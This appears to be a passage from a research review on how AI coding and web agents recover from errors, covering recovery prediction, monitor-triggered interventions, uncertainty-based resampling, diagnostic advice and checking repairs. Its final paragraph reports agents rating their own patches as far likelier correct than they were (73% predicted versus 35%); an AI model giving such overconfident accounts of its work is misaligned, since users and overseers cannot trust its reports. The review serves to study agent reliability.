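Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in the desktop and browser tasks and from 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. Successful recoveries took a median of two steps in the first set and three in the second, but the longest took 78 and 48. Many agents therefore need only a few more steps to recover, but allowing many more can sometimes help.

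Recovering from only some errors was associated with no more success than recovering from none. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Task difficulty may explain part of the higher completion rate after full recovery, since easier tasks make both recovery and completion more likely.

Duan and colleagues also built ReCoF, which uses the goal and up to five recent steps to predict whether the agent will recover. Depending on the model, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents did not resolve. About 30% of its warnings were about errors that agents did resolve. For the test, the researchers gave ReCoF the location of each error, whereas a live system would first have to detect the errors.

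No one acted on ReCoF's predictions, so they don't show how much harm an unnecessary intervention does. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured that harm in question answering, general assistance and simulated household tasks. A small model monitored each run and, when it predicted failure, either undid the last action or added a warning.

Suppose an agent fails a share p of its tasks. With an intervention, it solves a share r of those failed tasks but fails a share d of the tasks it had solved. Its success rate changes by p × r − (1 − p) × d, so the intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). If r were 30% and d were 10%, the threshold would be 25%. An agent that fails half its tasks would gain 10 percentage points, but one that fails 20% would lose 2.

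Interventions sometimes made an agent much less successful, even though the monitoring model predicted failure accurately. The model rated a step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time. On one set of questions, interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7 lost at most four points. The largest gain in the full evaluation was 2.8 points, for Qwen3-8B on household tasks that it almost always failed.

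Like the losses and gains in *XYEval*, r and d include changes that would occur if the agent simply ran again, but these should roughly cancel out in the net change. Anyone using such a system for coding would need to measure its effect on their own agent, especially if that agent already succeeds most of the time.

### Acting when the model is uncertain

A scaffold can also use the model's uncertainty to decide when to reconsider a step. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, by Almeida, Dasari and colleagues, tests this on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of repository tasks. The method estimates uncertainty at each step from signals returned by the model's provider, weights it by the type of action and carries it forward through the run. When confidence is low, the model generates the step again.

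Repeating steps that the scaffold chose using an uncertainty estimate raised the success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and made runs take 1.2 to 3.0 times as long. Extra attempts can help even if the scaffold chooses the steps badly, so isolating the value of the uncertainty estimate would require a control that repeats the same number of randomly chosen steps.

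Confident mistakes are harder to catch by looking for signs of uncertainty. A model that misreads the same issue in every run, as some did in Mehta's experiments, may show little uncertainty.

Revising code based on uncertainty usually made small models less accurate at writing single functions. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) had three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters rewrite their code when an estimate of uncertainty was high. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of six comparisons, because the models often replaced correct code with incorrect code. Rewriting until the code passed its tests raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points. If those tests also determined the final score, as the description suggests, this method could not have lowered accuracy. A coding agent usually has no access to the tests that will decide its result.

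### Specific diagnosis or general advice

Advice after a failure can describe what went wrong or give general guidance for the task. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) compared the two using programs that control a simulated robot arm. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, got up to five more attempts after each of 252 failures, with the scene reset each time.

| What the model received before a new attempt | Failures eventually solved |
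|---|---|
| No advice | 68.3% |
| Advice matched to its failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| The same advice every time | 86.1% |

Advice helped agents recover, but advice matched to the failure had no detectable benefit over mismatched advice. The mismatched advice was still about the right task, and an instruction to grasp an object at its center can help even if the previous attempt failed for another reason. But on a task that required the robot to hold a nut by its rim, the same instruction lowered the recovery rate from 97.5% to 82.5%.

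Mismatched advice can do more damage when it comes from a different kind of task. In *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined failures in three sets of non-coding tasks and identified the main problem in each. Their method, DARC, excludes remedies for other problems and uses training tasks to choose among the rest. On financial data, where answers often had the wrong format, DARC reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for generic advice and 37.8% for mismatched remedies. In simulated household tasks, it reached 91.9%, compared with 52.2% for both generic advice and mismatched remedies.

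The household agent's success rate rose to 90% only when it was told its main problem and also given a short list of suitable actions, ranked by rules written for these tasks. Telling it the problem alone left the rate at 39%, about the same as with no help. DARC also moves to its next remedy only when the benchmark reports that the last one failed, and a coding agent usually lacks that information.

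*Debugging the Debuggers* presents PROBE, a system that diagnoses a failed run from its detailed records. PROBE gives guidance for a new attempt only if the evidence supports specific actions within the agent's control. Across 257 failed runs from software work, office workflows and the repair of online services, it diagnosed 65% correctly, but only 22% succeeded on the new attempt. The best alternative achieved 9%. Even after a correct diagnosis, the agent often failed to find a working repair.

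A diagnosis seems most useful when it gives the agent information it lacks. Smytzek and colleagues' accounts of how a bug arose helped coding agents only when they concerned the right bug. These accounts identified the cause within the program, whereas a label such as "failed grasp" mostly names the symptom.

The methods differ in the information they need and in whether researchers measured their effect on task success.

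| Method | Information needed | Coding tasks | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling a claim | Which claim is wrong | No | No clear change; models flag more errors |
| Wink | The trajectory so far | Yes, real sessions | Not measured; fewer failed tool calls |
| ReCoF | Where the error occurred, recent steps and labeled past runs | No | None; it only predicts recovery |
| Interventions tested by Vasudev and colleagues | The run so far and past runs labeled by outcome | No | From a large loss to a gain of 2.8 points |
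| Resampling uncertain steps | Confidence signals from the model's provider | Yes, SWE-rebench | Gain of up to 15.6 points |
| Robot-arm advice | Notice of failure and guidance for the task | Robot programs only | Gain of 17 points over retrying |
| DARC | Past failures and automatic checks of success | No | Large gains in most tests |
| PROBE | Detailed records of a failed run | Yes, partly | 22% of failed runs succeed on a new attempt |

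### Undoing the error and checking the repair

Undoing an agent's last action may not be enough, because the error can be many steps earlier. In experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, undoing the action and letting the agent try again was not consistently better than keeping the action and adding a warning. Both methods made MiniMax-M2.1 perform much worse.

Starting over removes more of the old error than editing does. When Aphale and Singh showed the model its failed program and asked for an edit, it recovered from 21.4% of failures, compared with 85.3% when it wrote a new program with the same kind of advice. The two prompts also gave different instructions, so the old program may not explain the whole gap. In a repository, starting over means restoring the files as well as clearing the conversation, which also discards correct edits and useful findings. Shortening the context can likewise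 remove evidence along with the mistake.

A repair that runs without an error message may still be wrong. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) gave agents error diagnostics after failed attempts to calculate European statistics. All 20 retried programs then ran, but only 14 gave exactly the right answer. Without diagnostics, almost the same share of retries were exactly right (10 of 15).

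Agents also judge their finished work too favorably. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), asked agents to estimate the chance that a patch was correct. On 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, reviewers based on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate, but the true rate was 35%. Asking reviewers to look for bugs brought their estimates closest to the actual results. A verdict from hidden tests doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, and in BOBA-Bench even a message without details led agents to repair many of their errors.
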